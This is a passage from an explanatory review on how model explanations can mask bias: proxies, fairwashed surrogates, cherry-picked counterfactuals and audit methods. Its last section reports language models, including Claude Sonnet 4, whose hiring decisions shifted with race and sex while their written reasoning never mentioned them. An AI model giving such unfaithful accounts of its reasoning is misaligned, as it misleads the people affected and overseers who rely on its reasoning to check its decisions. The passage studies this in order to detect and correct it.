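Not all of the remaining gaps are evidence of unfairness. In California, the forest trained without sex as a feature correctly classified high-income men and women almost equally often, and its false positive rates for the two sexes differed by only 1.7 points. The remaining parity gap of 6.4 points is therefore mostly due to more men than women in the data having high incomes.

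Grabowicz and colleagues explain how removing a feature can raise the scores of its proxies. Suppose loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race, charging non-White applicants more, and ignore zip codes. A linear model trained on their decisions with all three features will also ignore zip codes. But if a developer deletes race and retrains the model, and salary is unrelated to race, the model will give zip codes a weight in proportion to their correlation with race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. It resembles the way some American banks once refused loans to people from certain neighbourhoods.

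An explanation of the trained model might give the zip code a high score, but it couldn't show why. The reason could be legitimate, such as the value of the house that secures the loan. Papanikou and colleagues trained models both with and without the protected attribute, which is more informative because it shows which features a model relies on more when the attribute is missing.

### Averages with and without signs

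Auditors looking for proxies have to average feature scores across many people, and how they average affects what they find. Papanikou and colleagues found on the Adult data that taking absolute values before averaging hides which group a feature harms.

Keeping the signs can also hide bias. The bank's original model deducted ten points from women, so sex scored −5 for every woman and +5 for every man. The signed average over all applicants is zero, so an auditor has to average each group separately. Scores can also cancel within a group. If a bank deducted ten points from women under 40 and added ten points for women over 40, the signed average for women could be zero even though sex affected every woman's result. Averaging the scores without their signs would reveal that influence.

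Signed averages have another advantage, which Begley and colleagues exploit. Their method amounts to taking each feature's average SHAP score for men and subtracting its average for women. Because every person's scores add up to the output minus the base value, these differences add up to the gap between the groups:

$$\sum_i\bigl(\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{men}}-\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{women}}\bigr)=\bar f^{\,\text{men}}-\bar f^{\,\text{women}}$$

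Here $\bar\phi_i$ is the average score of feature $i$ in a group and $\bar f$ is the group's average output. Under the one-point-per-hour rule, men average 55 points and women 45. Working hours account for all ten points of the difference and sex for none. When the bank adds ten points for women, hours still contribute 10 but sex contributes −10, so the total difference is zero. The gap in approval rates can be split up in the same way by explaining the approvals (1 for yes, 0 for no) instead of the points. Hours then account for the whole 50-percentage-point gap under the one-point-per-hour rule.

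The sum equals the parity gap only if the averages cover everyone in both groups. Papanikou and colleagues averaged LIME and SHAP scores only over people with favourable predictions, so their figures may not add up to the gap.

An auditor who can calculate these averages could also measure the gap directly, so the averages are useful mainly for breaking the gap down by feature. Begley and colleagues also calculated how much each feature contributes to accuracy. On Adult, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and also contributed heavily to the parity gap. A developer can use these two results to judge how dropping marital status might reduce both accuracy and the gap, but they aren't enough to decide whether the model should use it.

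### Scores that follow influence through proxies

The usual way of computing SHAP misses the bank's indirect bias because, when an applicant's hours are unknown, it averages over the hours of all applicants, regardless of sex. The expected score is then 50 points for both a woman and a man, so learning an applicant's sex seems to make no difference. Researchers call the resulting scores marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values use the average over applicants of the same sex instead, which gives an expected score of 45 points for a woman and 55 for a man.

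Heskes, Claassen and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). These scores are based on what would happen if someone set a feature to a given value, which depends on what causes what. If being a woman leads people to work fewer hours, setting sex to "woman" lowers the expected hours. If sex and hours only share a common cause, setting one leaves the other unchanged.

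The table applies these methods to a woman and a man who both work 30 hours. Each scores 45 points, five below the average.

| Method | Woman: sex | Woman: hours | Man: sex | Man: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Conditional | −2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| Causal, sex affects hours, all credit to the root cause | −5 | 0 | +5 | −10 |
| Causal, sex does not affect hours | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

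Men's average score is ten points above women's. The version that gives all the credit to the root cause recovers the full difference, from −5 to +5. Conditional values recover half, because they average over both orders of learning sex and hours, and sex adds nothing once hours are known. Heskes and colleagues also describe a causal version that averages over both orders and would match the conditional row if sex affects hours. They think the choice between causal versions may depend on context.

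The −2.5 for sex could mislead a reader into thinking the model uses sex. Some researchers therefore prefer marginal values, arguing that an explanation should describe the algorithm rather than the world around it. Heskes and colleagues avoid the confusion by splitting each score into a direct and an indirect part. In the root-cause row, the woman's score for sex has a direct part of zero and an indirect part of −5. For a lender, the two parts correspond roughly to direct and indirect discrimination.

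This approach requires someone to know how the features affect one another. Heskes and colleagues constructed four different causal structures that produce identical data, so data of this kind can't be used to determine which structure is right. Two auditors with the same model and the same records could therefore report scores of −5 and zero for the same woman if they disagree about whether sex affects working hours.

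Conditional values don't require causal assumptions, but they can miss a proxy feature whose spread differs between groups while its average doesn't. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the model's output rises with a single number, which is equally likely to be −1 or 1 in one group and −2 or 2 in the other. Both groups average zero, so learning someone's group doesn't change the expected output, and the conditional score for the group is zero. But if a lender approved only people above 1.5, it would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first. Explaining the approvals instead of the output would expose the difference here.

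Mougan and colleagues suggest calculating SHAP scores for every feature except the protected attribute, then training a second model to predict each person's group from those scores. If the features affect both groups in the same way, the second model can do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. With the bank's working-hours rule, its AUC could reach 0.875. The second model can also show which features revealed the group. The test requires data on everyone's group but not a causal model, and it ignores group differences that the original model doesn't use.

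The test is strict. Mougan and colleagues prove that a model whose scores are independent of the group also satisfies demographic parity, but a model can satisfy parity without having independent scores. The bank that adds ten points for women has no parity gap but would still fail, because its scores for working hours differ between men and women as much as before. A model that used a feature for a good reason would fail too. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more selective departments, and Grabowicz and colleagues cite this as a lawful connection between sex and admission. A model that took the choice of department into account would still fail the test.

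Grabowicz and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They want to remove the protected attribute's influence but leave the other features with the influence they had before. They train the model with the attribute included, and then average its predictions over the values that the attribute can take:

$$\hat y(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Z'}\bigl[y(x,Z')\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the full model, $x$ stands for the other features, and $Z'$ is a value of the protected attribute drawn at random from the population. In the interest rate example, the full model has already learned not to use zip codes. Averaging over race then gives everyone with the same salary the same rate, and zip code never becomes a substitute for race.

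This method doesn't require knowing how race and zip codes are connected, but it makes other causal assumptions. The features and the protected attribute must directly affect the decisions, and the data must include everything that influences both the features and the decisions. If the clerks had also considered wealth, but the data didn't record it, the full model could attribute part of wealth's effect to race. The other features must also be free of discrimination. If employers paid non-White workers less for the same skills, the bank would have to correct the salaries first. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that skipping this step would leave indirect discrimination in place, and that people could misuse any such method to justify a system as fair.

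They tested the method with logistic regressions on the COMPAS, German Credit and Adult datasets. It removed the influence of the protected attribute and preserved the influence of the two features most correlated with it. Most of the competing methods had smaller parity gaps, but they used the protected attribute, changed the influence of a correlated feature or lost much more accuracy. The method would leave the bank's 50-point gap unchanged if working hours had always mattered in their own right, because it removes only the influence that comes from sex.

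### Training a model to give protected attributes low scores

Developers can also penalise a model during training whenever a protected attribute gets a high score. This may lower the score without reducing the bias.

Begley and colleagues saw this on the Adult data. Using a method from Dimanov and colleagues, they retrained a model with a penalty on the influence of sex until sex had no effect on the output. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of the test cases, and its parity gap barely changed, falling from 0.193 to 0.184. The scores for marital status and family relationship rose. An auditor who checked only the score for sex would have thought the problem was solved. Begley and colleagues' breakdown still exposed the gap, because the contributions of all the features have to add up to it.

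Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), of the credit-reporting company Experian, got better results with a different penalty in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*. They imagine an outside auditor who fits a surrogate to the model's outputs and examines the surrogate's SHAP scores. During training, they penalise the model for any SHAP score the protected attribute has in this surrogate.

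This can work because the surrogate in their main method is a linear regression with the protected attribute as its only input, so its coefficient is the difference between the two groups' average scores. For the bank that rewards working hours, such a surrogate would give women a coefficient of −10 even though the model doesn't use sex as an input. The penalty therefore applies to the whole gap, including the part that comes through proxies. If the auditor added working hours to the surrogate, the coefficient for sex would drop to zero, and so would the penalty.

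Parity gaps fell on all three of Hickey and colleagues' datasets. On artificial data with a very large gap, a strong penalty reduced the gap by about 35 points and lowered accuracy by four points. On commercial credit data, where the protected group was people over 50, the strongest penalty eliminated the gap by raising every applicant's score above the cut-off, so the model approved everyone. A milder penalty left a gap of 3.5 points but produced a more useful model. The researchers acknowledge that a low score in the auditor's surrogate doesn't guarantee fairness by statistical measures.

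Wang and colleagues tested training of this kind on their hate-speech detectors. They added a penalty for the scores that an explanation method gives to words naming a group:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training error, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average size of the scores on those words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dimanov and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose it by a combination of accuracy and fairness, and they think this difference explains why their results were more favourable.

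Gaps in false negatives (hateful comments that the detector misses) shrank considerably for race, gender and religion, and accuracy mostly held up. Other measures improved for some kinds of bias but not all. The table gives the results for racial bias in BERT with penalties based on Integrated Gradients. The L1 and L2 penalties differ in how they combine the many numbers that represent a word.

| Racial bias, in percentage points | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
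|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positives | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false negatives | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The gap in false positives, which are harmless comments marked as toxic, more than tripled. This happened even though Wang and colleagues had selected a separate model for each row based on that row's measure, and had picked this one to keep the gap small.

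Another penalty, based on multiplying each gradient by the input, reduced individual unfairness for race to 1.47 points. A simpler method, which doesn't use explanations, is to add copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. This reduced it to 0.55 points, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.001. But any model that has learned to ignore words naming a group will score close to zero on this measure, and the published results for the combination omit its accuracy.

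Wang and colleagues repeated their detection test on BERT models trained to reduce racial bias, to see whether the training had made explanations useless for detecting bias. They again measured how closely the scores on words naming a group followed individual unfairness. Occlusion and most of the methods based on the length of a gradient worked about as well as before, and sometimes better. Attention scores became much less informative, especially when the training had penalised attention. Integrated Gradients also became somewhat less informative after training with gradient-based penalties.

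Attention was one of the most effective penalties for BERT, so a developer might well choose it for training, but should not then cite low attention scores as evidence that the model is fair. Occlusion is a safer check because it directly measures the word's effect on the output, however that effect passes through the network.

These results address only part of the concern, because Wang and colleagues measured a correlation, which doesn't change if every score shrinks by the same factor. If three comments' scores fell from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 after training, an auditor who ranked them would still find the most biased prediction. But someone who saw only the explanation with the 0.06 score would probably conclude that the group hardly mattered.

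The test also covers only words on a list. If training had made the model rely less on "Black" and more on the name of a neighbourhood or a feature of dialect, neither the scores nor individual unfairness would have shown the change. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal it. The wider gap in false positives is consistent with such a shift, but it could also be due to chance, since each figure averages only three training runs.

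## Explanations selected to make a biased model look fair

The explanations discussed so far hid a model's bias by accident. A company can also compare several explanations and pick the one that shows the least bias.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". A surrogate meets the paper's measurable criterion for fairwashing if it has high fidelity to the model but a much smaller demographic parity gap. The criterion doesn't depend on intent, so a surrogate can meet it by accident.

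Aïvodji and colleagues showed that an unfair model can have simple surrogates that agree with most of its decisions and look much fairer than the model is. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that other researchers have shown that a model can treat real people unfairly while its LIME and SHAP explanations look unbiased.

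### Why there is room to choose

To select a flattering explanation, a company needs several defensible ones to choose from, and it usually has them. Many surrogates imitate a model with about equal fidelity, but their parity gaps can be very different, as the bound on those gaps showed. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. They also found that a surrogate chosen to look fair for the people who had demanded an explanation looked fair for other people too, and could also serve as the explanation of a different model. An auditor therefore can't expose such a surrogate just by trying it on new applicants.

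A single refusal also has many true counterfactual explanations. The bank's applicant earned £42,000, owed £10,000 and scored 47 points, three fewer than a loan required.

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| She owes £8,500 | 50 |
| She earns £45,000 | 50 |
| She is a man | 57 |

All three explanations are true, but only the last mentions sex. Each changes one feature, so a rule to change as few features as possible wouldn't decide between them. The bank could instead divide each change by the feature's typical spread and pick the smallest result. If that spread is £10,000 for income, £3,000 for debt and 0.5 for sex (coded as 0 or 1), the scaled changes are 0.3 for income, 0.5 for debt and 2 for sex. The bank would then tell her to earn more, and could defend the choice with a standard formula.

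Explanation methods also give conflicting results, as LIME, SHAP and DiCE did about race on the Adult data. A company that runs all three can publish the result it likes best.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues illustrate cherry-picking with a lender, Bob, who says he prefers explanations that involve changing as few features as possible. He refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. She never learns that being a man would have been enough the first time. Bob's stated preference favoured that explanation, since it involves one change instead of two, but he gave the other to avoid mentioning gender.

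In their general definition, a provider has a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a utility function that scores explanations, for example by how few features they change. The models and methods produce a set of possible explanations for a case $x$. The utility function ranks them from best to worst, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Giving the explanation $e$ is cherry-picking if

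$$\operatorname{rank}_x(e)>1$$

which means that the provider had a better explanation by its own standard.

This definition doesn't cover every selection that hides bias. A bank that decided in advance never to mention sex would follow its rule in every letter, and no applicant would learn that women lose ten points. Such a rule is easy to defend because applicants can't act on an explanation that cites their sex. Hinns and colleagues assume that the provider's rule is sound and leave aside whether it is fair.

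A provider can also choose the rule after seeing the explanations. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. In their example, a 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and any of five sets of changes would get her a loan. The table shows two of them, with distances calculated after putting all the features on a common scale.

| Changes | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be a man | 2 | 1.044 |
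| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Of the five explanations, the first changes the fewest features and the second is the nearest. A provider that wants to avoid mentioning gender can look at both, give the second, and then say that it always picks the nearest.

Hinns and colleagues consider how much an outside auditor could detect with different kinds of access. With full access, the auditor has the code, the data, the random seeds and the stated rule, and can rerun everything. They tested this case with a random forest trained on the Adult data and ten runs of DiCE for each person. The provider secretly favoured counterfactuals that left sex, family relationship and marital status unchanged. When the provider claimed to pick the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could catch the deception by rerunning ten cases. When the provider claimed to pick the counterfactual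 with the fewest changes, the deception showed up in none of those ten cases, but in eight of the first 100. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss it 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

Even if rerunning the stated procedure reproduces the explanations exactly, this shows only that the procedure could have produced them. The provider may have tried other procedures and discarded their results.

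An auditor with partial access may lack the model or the seeds, for example. Hinns and colleagues compared DiCE when it could change any feature with DiCE when it could change only non-sensitive ones. They made 100 pairs of runs with different seeds and averaged each run over 500 cases. In 25 pairs, the restricted version changed fewer features, so its cherry-picked explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and a narrower search can keep it from making unnecessary changes. Changing the seed of the counterfactual search affected the results more than changing the model's seed, and switching to another version of DiCE affected them even more.

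Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from others, which fairly describes what an auditor can learn from a single run. But the restricted version looked no better in the other 75 pairs, so an auditor who could make many runs would have some evidence. The study relied on general measures of quality, such as how many features change and how realistic the altered case is. An auditor would have a more direct clue if a bank's letters never mentioned sex but the counterfactuals the auditor generated for the same people often did. The bank could still reply that it leaves out whatever applicants can't change.

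The third kind of access is to the explanations alone, as when applicants or journalists pool refusal letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the auditor knows nothing about the models, methods or rule, because any explanation could have come from some model and method, and nobody can rule out that a better explanation exists. The auditor can check slightly more if the provider claims to use a simple model, such as a linear model of income and sex. Suppose the letters tell refused women that they needed to earn more than €50,000, and refused men that they needed to earn less than €50,000. The claim must then be false, because such a model can't favour higher incomes for women and lower incomes for men.

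### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because detection works so poorly, Hinns and colleagues recommend reducing the provider's choices. Providers should disclose their full procedure, including every setting, and either take random seeds from a list declared in advance or combine the results of several seeds. They should limit computing by number of steps, since a time limit can give different results on different hardware. Hinns and colleagues also want regulators and industries such as banking to agree on common standards, including which counterfactual counts as best.

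How much this would help the bank's applicant depends on the standard. If every bank had to use the scaled distances above, every bank would tell her about income. A regulator who wanted to expose direct discrimination could instead require lenders to rerun each refused application with the applicant's sex changed and report any decision that changes, though this test would still miss a penalty for part-time work.

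### Comparing errors between groups

For surrogates, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* suggested that fidelity might be unusually low in some subgroups. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) developed a test of this kind, FRAUD-Detect. People who suspect bias give an auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the company supplies a surrogate to explain those decisions. The auditor runs the surrogate on the same people and compares its errors between groups, without access to the model itself.

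The test works because a surrogate that hides a gap has to make different errors for each group. In an earlier example, a model approved 60% of group A and 44% of group B, and a surrogate approved 52% of both. With 100 people in each group, the surrogate's errors could look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's approvals that the surrogate also approves | 52 of 60 (87%) | 44 of 44 (100%) |
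| Model's refusals that the surrogate approves | 0 of 40 (0%) | 8 of 56 (14%) |

Fidelity is the same in both groups, but these rates differ. FRAUD-Detect combines the differences into one number and raises an alarm if that number is above a threshold.

A surrogate can also understate bias without making different errors for each group. Let $T$ be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate copies, $F$ the share of the model's refusals that it turns into approvals, and $p_g$ the share of group $g$ that the model approves. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, the surrogate approves $p_gT+(1-p_g)F$ of each group, and its gap is

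$$(T-F)(p_1-p_0)$$

With $T$ at 90% and $F$ at 10%, a 16-point gap shrinks to 12.8 points. FRAUD-Detect would find nothing, because the error rates are equal for both groups. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate if the model is unfair. That conclusion is too strong, because a surrogate with unequal errors can preserve the gap or exaggerate it, and they assume that exaggeration doesn't occur. But their result shows that an honest surrogate can make a model look fairer than it is.

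They tested the detector on several kinds of model and three datasets. In one experiment on the COMPAS data, halving the surrogate's parity gap quadrupled the measure of unequal errors. They then asked how much of a model's gap a company could hide if it knew about the test. For a model with a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate with no gap could pass when the threshold was 0.2. When the threshold was 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points. The detector is therefore robust only if the threshold is low, and even at 0.1 the company could hide half the gap.

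A low threshold can also flag honestly built surrogates, since these make unequal errors too, as the fidelity gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues measured show. A positive result from FRAUD-Detect is therefore better evidence that a surrogate is misleading than that the company meant it to be. An auditor who only has to decide whether to accept the surrogate doesn't need to establish intent.

More simply, the auditor can calculate the model's gap among the complainants, using each person's group and the decision they received, and compare it with the surrogate's. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues correctly object that the two gaps can differ for innocent reasons, but the comparison would still stop the auditor from believing the surrogate. The complainants' gap wouldn't be a reliable figure for all customers, because people who complain may not be typical.

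### Checking against real decisions

The decisions in these tests have to come from the people who received them. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider an auditor who can only query an interface the company built for audits. The company can connect a fair model to this interface and keep using an unfair one on its customers. If the answers are consistent and satisfy the legal standard, no number of queries will reveal the switch. The current version of their paper mentions that during the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one, which they could see only because they had both sources.

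The remedy is to compare the audit interface with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the pages that ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. The public pages may show a user's name but not the user's gender, so the auditor has to guess gender from the name and will sometimes be wrong. If the guess is right with probability $p$ and the company has altered a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the expected share of mismatches is

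$$\gamma p+(1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy, so an honest company would produce mismatches 5.8% of the time, and a company that altered 10% of its answers would produce them 14.6% of the time. In their test on the Adult data, 127 such cross-checks among 750 queries were enough to detect manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to learn the accuracy of the guesses from an outside source, such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure itself could pass off its manipulation as ordinary mismatches.

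This method distinguishes between a system being unfair and its owner having manipulated the audit, which call for different legal responses. However, it checks decisions rather than explanations. Real decisions can show that an explanation is false, for example if women who earn £42,000 and owe £8,500 are still refused. But they can't show anything wrong with the bank's letter about debt, because the letter is true.

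### Proofs that an explanation came from the deployed model

An applicant can't cross-check hundreds of decisions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would let her check her own explanation while the bank keeps its model secret. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the model but fits only that model. With each decision, the bank sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify, without seeing the model's weights, that the bank calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model.

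The proof also covers the random choices in LIME. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two together determine which altered copies of her file LIME uses, so the bank can't keep drawing copies until it gets an explanation it likes. To save time, the proof only verifies that the bank's solution for LIME's linear model is close to the best possible one, instead of repeating the calculation that fits the model.

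Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, and on random forests of five or six trees. For the networks, generating a proof for standard LIME with 300 altered copies took at most about a minute and a half, and verifying it took at most 0.12 seconds. Generating a proof took almost five minutes for a variant that first looks for the nearest case with a different decision. These times would be acceptable for a loan decision, but many models in use are far larger than these networks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that regulation doesn't currently support proofs of this kind.

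The system prevents a bank from explaining one model and using another, but a correctly calculated explanation can still hide bias. If the bank commits to a version of LIME that shows only two features, the proof will confirm the explanation even if it leaves out sex. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't stop a company from training a biased model so that its explanations look innocuous. They suggest that proofs about the training might help.

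### Whether queries alone can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, which requires a model to apply the same criteria to every group. They derive this from the proposition that any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will produce the same distribution of explanations for some pair of models, even though one model's own explanations are fair and the other's are unfair.

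Their definition of fairness depends only on a model's explanations, comparing those given to similar people in different groups. If a method gives two models the same explanation for every person, either both models satisfy the definition or neither does, so the proposition would contradict itself.

The contradiction does not arise if only the overall mix of explanations has to be the same. Suppose two banks each send half of their applicants a letter about debt and the other half a letter about income. The first bank chooses the letter based on the applicant's finances, while the second writes to all women about debt and all men about income. The overall mix is the same, but only the second bank is unfair by the definition. An auditor who sorted the letters by sex would notice this immediately, so this reading gives no reason to think that explanations can't reveal the unfairness.

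Popoola and Sheppard's proof sketch instead describes a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives the same outputs as a fair model on every query from the explanation method. The method therefore produces the same explanations for both models, so the discriminating model counts as fair by their definition. It can be called unfair only by another standard, such as how it treats the real applicants. The sketch therefore supports only the weaker claim that a discriminating model can receive a fair model's explanations.

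That weaker claim still matters because it means that innocent-looking explanations don't prove a model is fair. But it doesn't rule out every method based on queries. The model in the sketch can only hide its bias if the queries differ from real cases. If the method also queries the files of real applicants, the model has to produce the same outputs as it does in practice, or the auditor can detect the difference by comparing its outputs with the decisions those applicants received. Popoola and Sheppard describe the earlier work they build on as a set of specific constructions rather than a universal impossibility theorem.

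They also offer a causal argument. Each person in the data belongs to only one group, so the data can't show what explanation a woman would have received as a man. Anyone who can query the model can still test its direct use of sex by changing the sex on her file. Proxies such as working hours are harder to test, because nobody can observe how many hours she would have worked as a man.

Popoola and Sheppard tell auditors that post-hoc explanations provide a lower bound on fairness but not a certificate. A lower bound would mean that the model is at least as fair as it looks, which their argument denies. More accurately, explanations can provide evidence of unfairness but can't prove its absence.

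### The case for interpretable models

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. She wants developers to build interpretable models instead, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Her best-known argument is that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the same as the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes this argument and responds to it.

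*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a later article that Rudin co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, and complains that most people don't try. In one of its examples, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary black-box model during the 2018 California wildfires.

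An interpretable model makes fairwashing harder because the company doesn't need a surrogate and so can't choose a flattering one. But this only helps if people can see the model. The bank's formula in this example is about as interpretable as a model can be, yet the bank could still send a letter that mentions only debt. Even a published formula doesn't show how often each group gets a loan, as with the rule that awards one point for each hour worked. Applicants would also need some assurance that the bank uses the formula it published.

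Several philosophers argue that even if explanations must be wrong, it does not follow that they should not be used. *SIDEs* (2024) points out that scientists deliberately use models that are false in some respects, such as idealized ones, and learn a lot from them. It argues that explanations should be judged by whether they are useful idealizations or deceptive ones, and proposes a framework for telling the two apart. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Fleisher uses a similar idea to answer what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that a separate explanation system works so differently from the black box that it can only rationalize the decisions. He replies that explanations should be judged by whether they help people understand the model, and that idealized ones can do so.

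Other replies stress practical benefits. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, the *Hastings Center Report* version of the medical article, argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' understanding of a system and make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single cases can reveal patterns that an overall account might miss. It adds that human experts also explain their judgements unreliably, and that we respond by checking experts rather than ignoring them. It therefore calls for systematic testing of post-hoc methods.

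These replies refute the claim that an explanation is worthless unless it is perfectly faithful, but they are much weaker against fairwashing. A scientist who leaves friction out of a model usually says so and has no interest in misleading colleagues, whereas a bank that leaves sex out of an explanation may be trying to avoid a lawsuit. The medical article also lists helping clinicians justify their decisions as a benefit of explanations, but a company that fairwashes its model uses explanations to justify its decisions too.

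Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* comes closest to addressing this. He argues that people can often judge whether a decision is justified from an explanation that isn't fully faithful, as long as it resembles the reasons a person would give for an action and lets them track how the system behaves. The letter about debt gives an ordinary human reason, and readers can use it to predict correctly what would happen if the applicant owed less. It fails Zerilli's second condition only if tracking the system's behaviour includes knowing how it would treat a man. Under that reading the explanation has to reveal the bias; otherwise, a fairwashed explanation can pass.

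Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where the company and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests and an interpretable model would be about as accurate, as may often be true for loans. It is weaker where developers explain a model to themselves, since they gain nothing by choosing a misleading explanation. It also offers little help with large language models, because nobody has yet built an interpretable replacement for them.

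## Language models that do not mention what moved their decisions

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. LIME and SHAP explain a model from outside, by altering a case and recording how the output changes. A chain of thought also reads like an explanation, but the model writes it word by word, the same way it writes the answer, and nothing in this process checks the text against whatever led to the decision.

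The chain of thought also comes before the answer, so unlike a SHAP score, it can affect the answer. To test whether it does, one can cut the reasoning short or replace it and see whether the answer changes. But even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out what influenced the reasoning. For example, an applicant's race might influence which of her weaknesses the model writes about, and those weaknesses might then lead it to reject her application.

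In an early example from 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that language models chose stereotyped answers to questions about social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in hiring, cites this result as a reason to test its prompts both with and without a request for a rationale.

### Hiring decisions that depend on race and sex

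Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés, changed the names to signal a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. With short, simple prompts, the warnings worked, and the models treated the groups almost equally. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. One test used Meta's description of itself, which praises diversity, but the gaps stayed about as large when the researchers removed that praise.

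Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no justification in the reasoning that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which in one setting had an interview rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not acknowledge a demographic factor in any of them. With 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgement could still be a few per cent, but is unlikely to be higher.

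Removing names from the résumés would not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, several models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges. Asking the models to reason before deciding didn't reliably help either. It removed a racial gap of six to nine points in one setting, but the gap came back when the models were also told to select only the top 10% of candidates.

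Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models from inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction along which the model encodes race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, they move each list to the midpoint between the groups along both directions:

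$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\bigl(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

Here $v$ is the original list, $u_d$ is the direction for race or sex, $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction, and $b_d$ is the midpoint. If texts about women average 4 on the direction for sex and texts about men average 2, every résumé ends up at 3.

The correction worked on real résumés even though the directions came from invented texts in another dataset. In the four open models tested, it kept the gaps, including those that came from college membership, below 2.5 points and usually below one. On a general knowledge test, scores fell by half a point or less for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. The correction requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't apply it. Where the correction works, race has little influence on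 the decision, so reasoning that leaves out race is more accurate.

### A search for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to look at race and sex. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search so that it could also find factors nobody had thought of. They looked for unverbalized biases, which they define as factors that shift the model's decisions in one direction but that the model rarely cites as a reason.

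To test the first condition, they write two versions of each case $x$, one that strengthens the factor ($x^+$) and one that weakens or reverses it ($x^-$). If $M$ is 1 when the model approves and 0 when it refuses, the decision can flip in two ways:

$$D^+=\{x: M(x^+)=1,\ M(x^-)=0\},\qquad D^-=\{x: M(x^+)=0,\ M(x^-)=1\}$$

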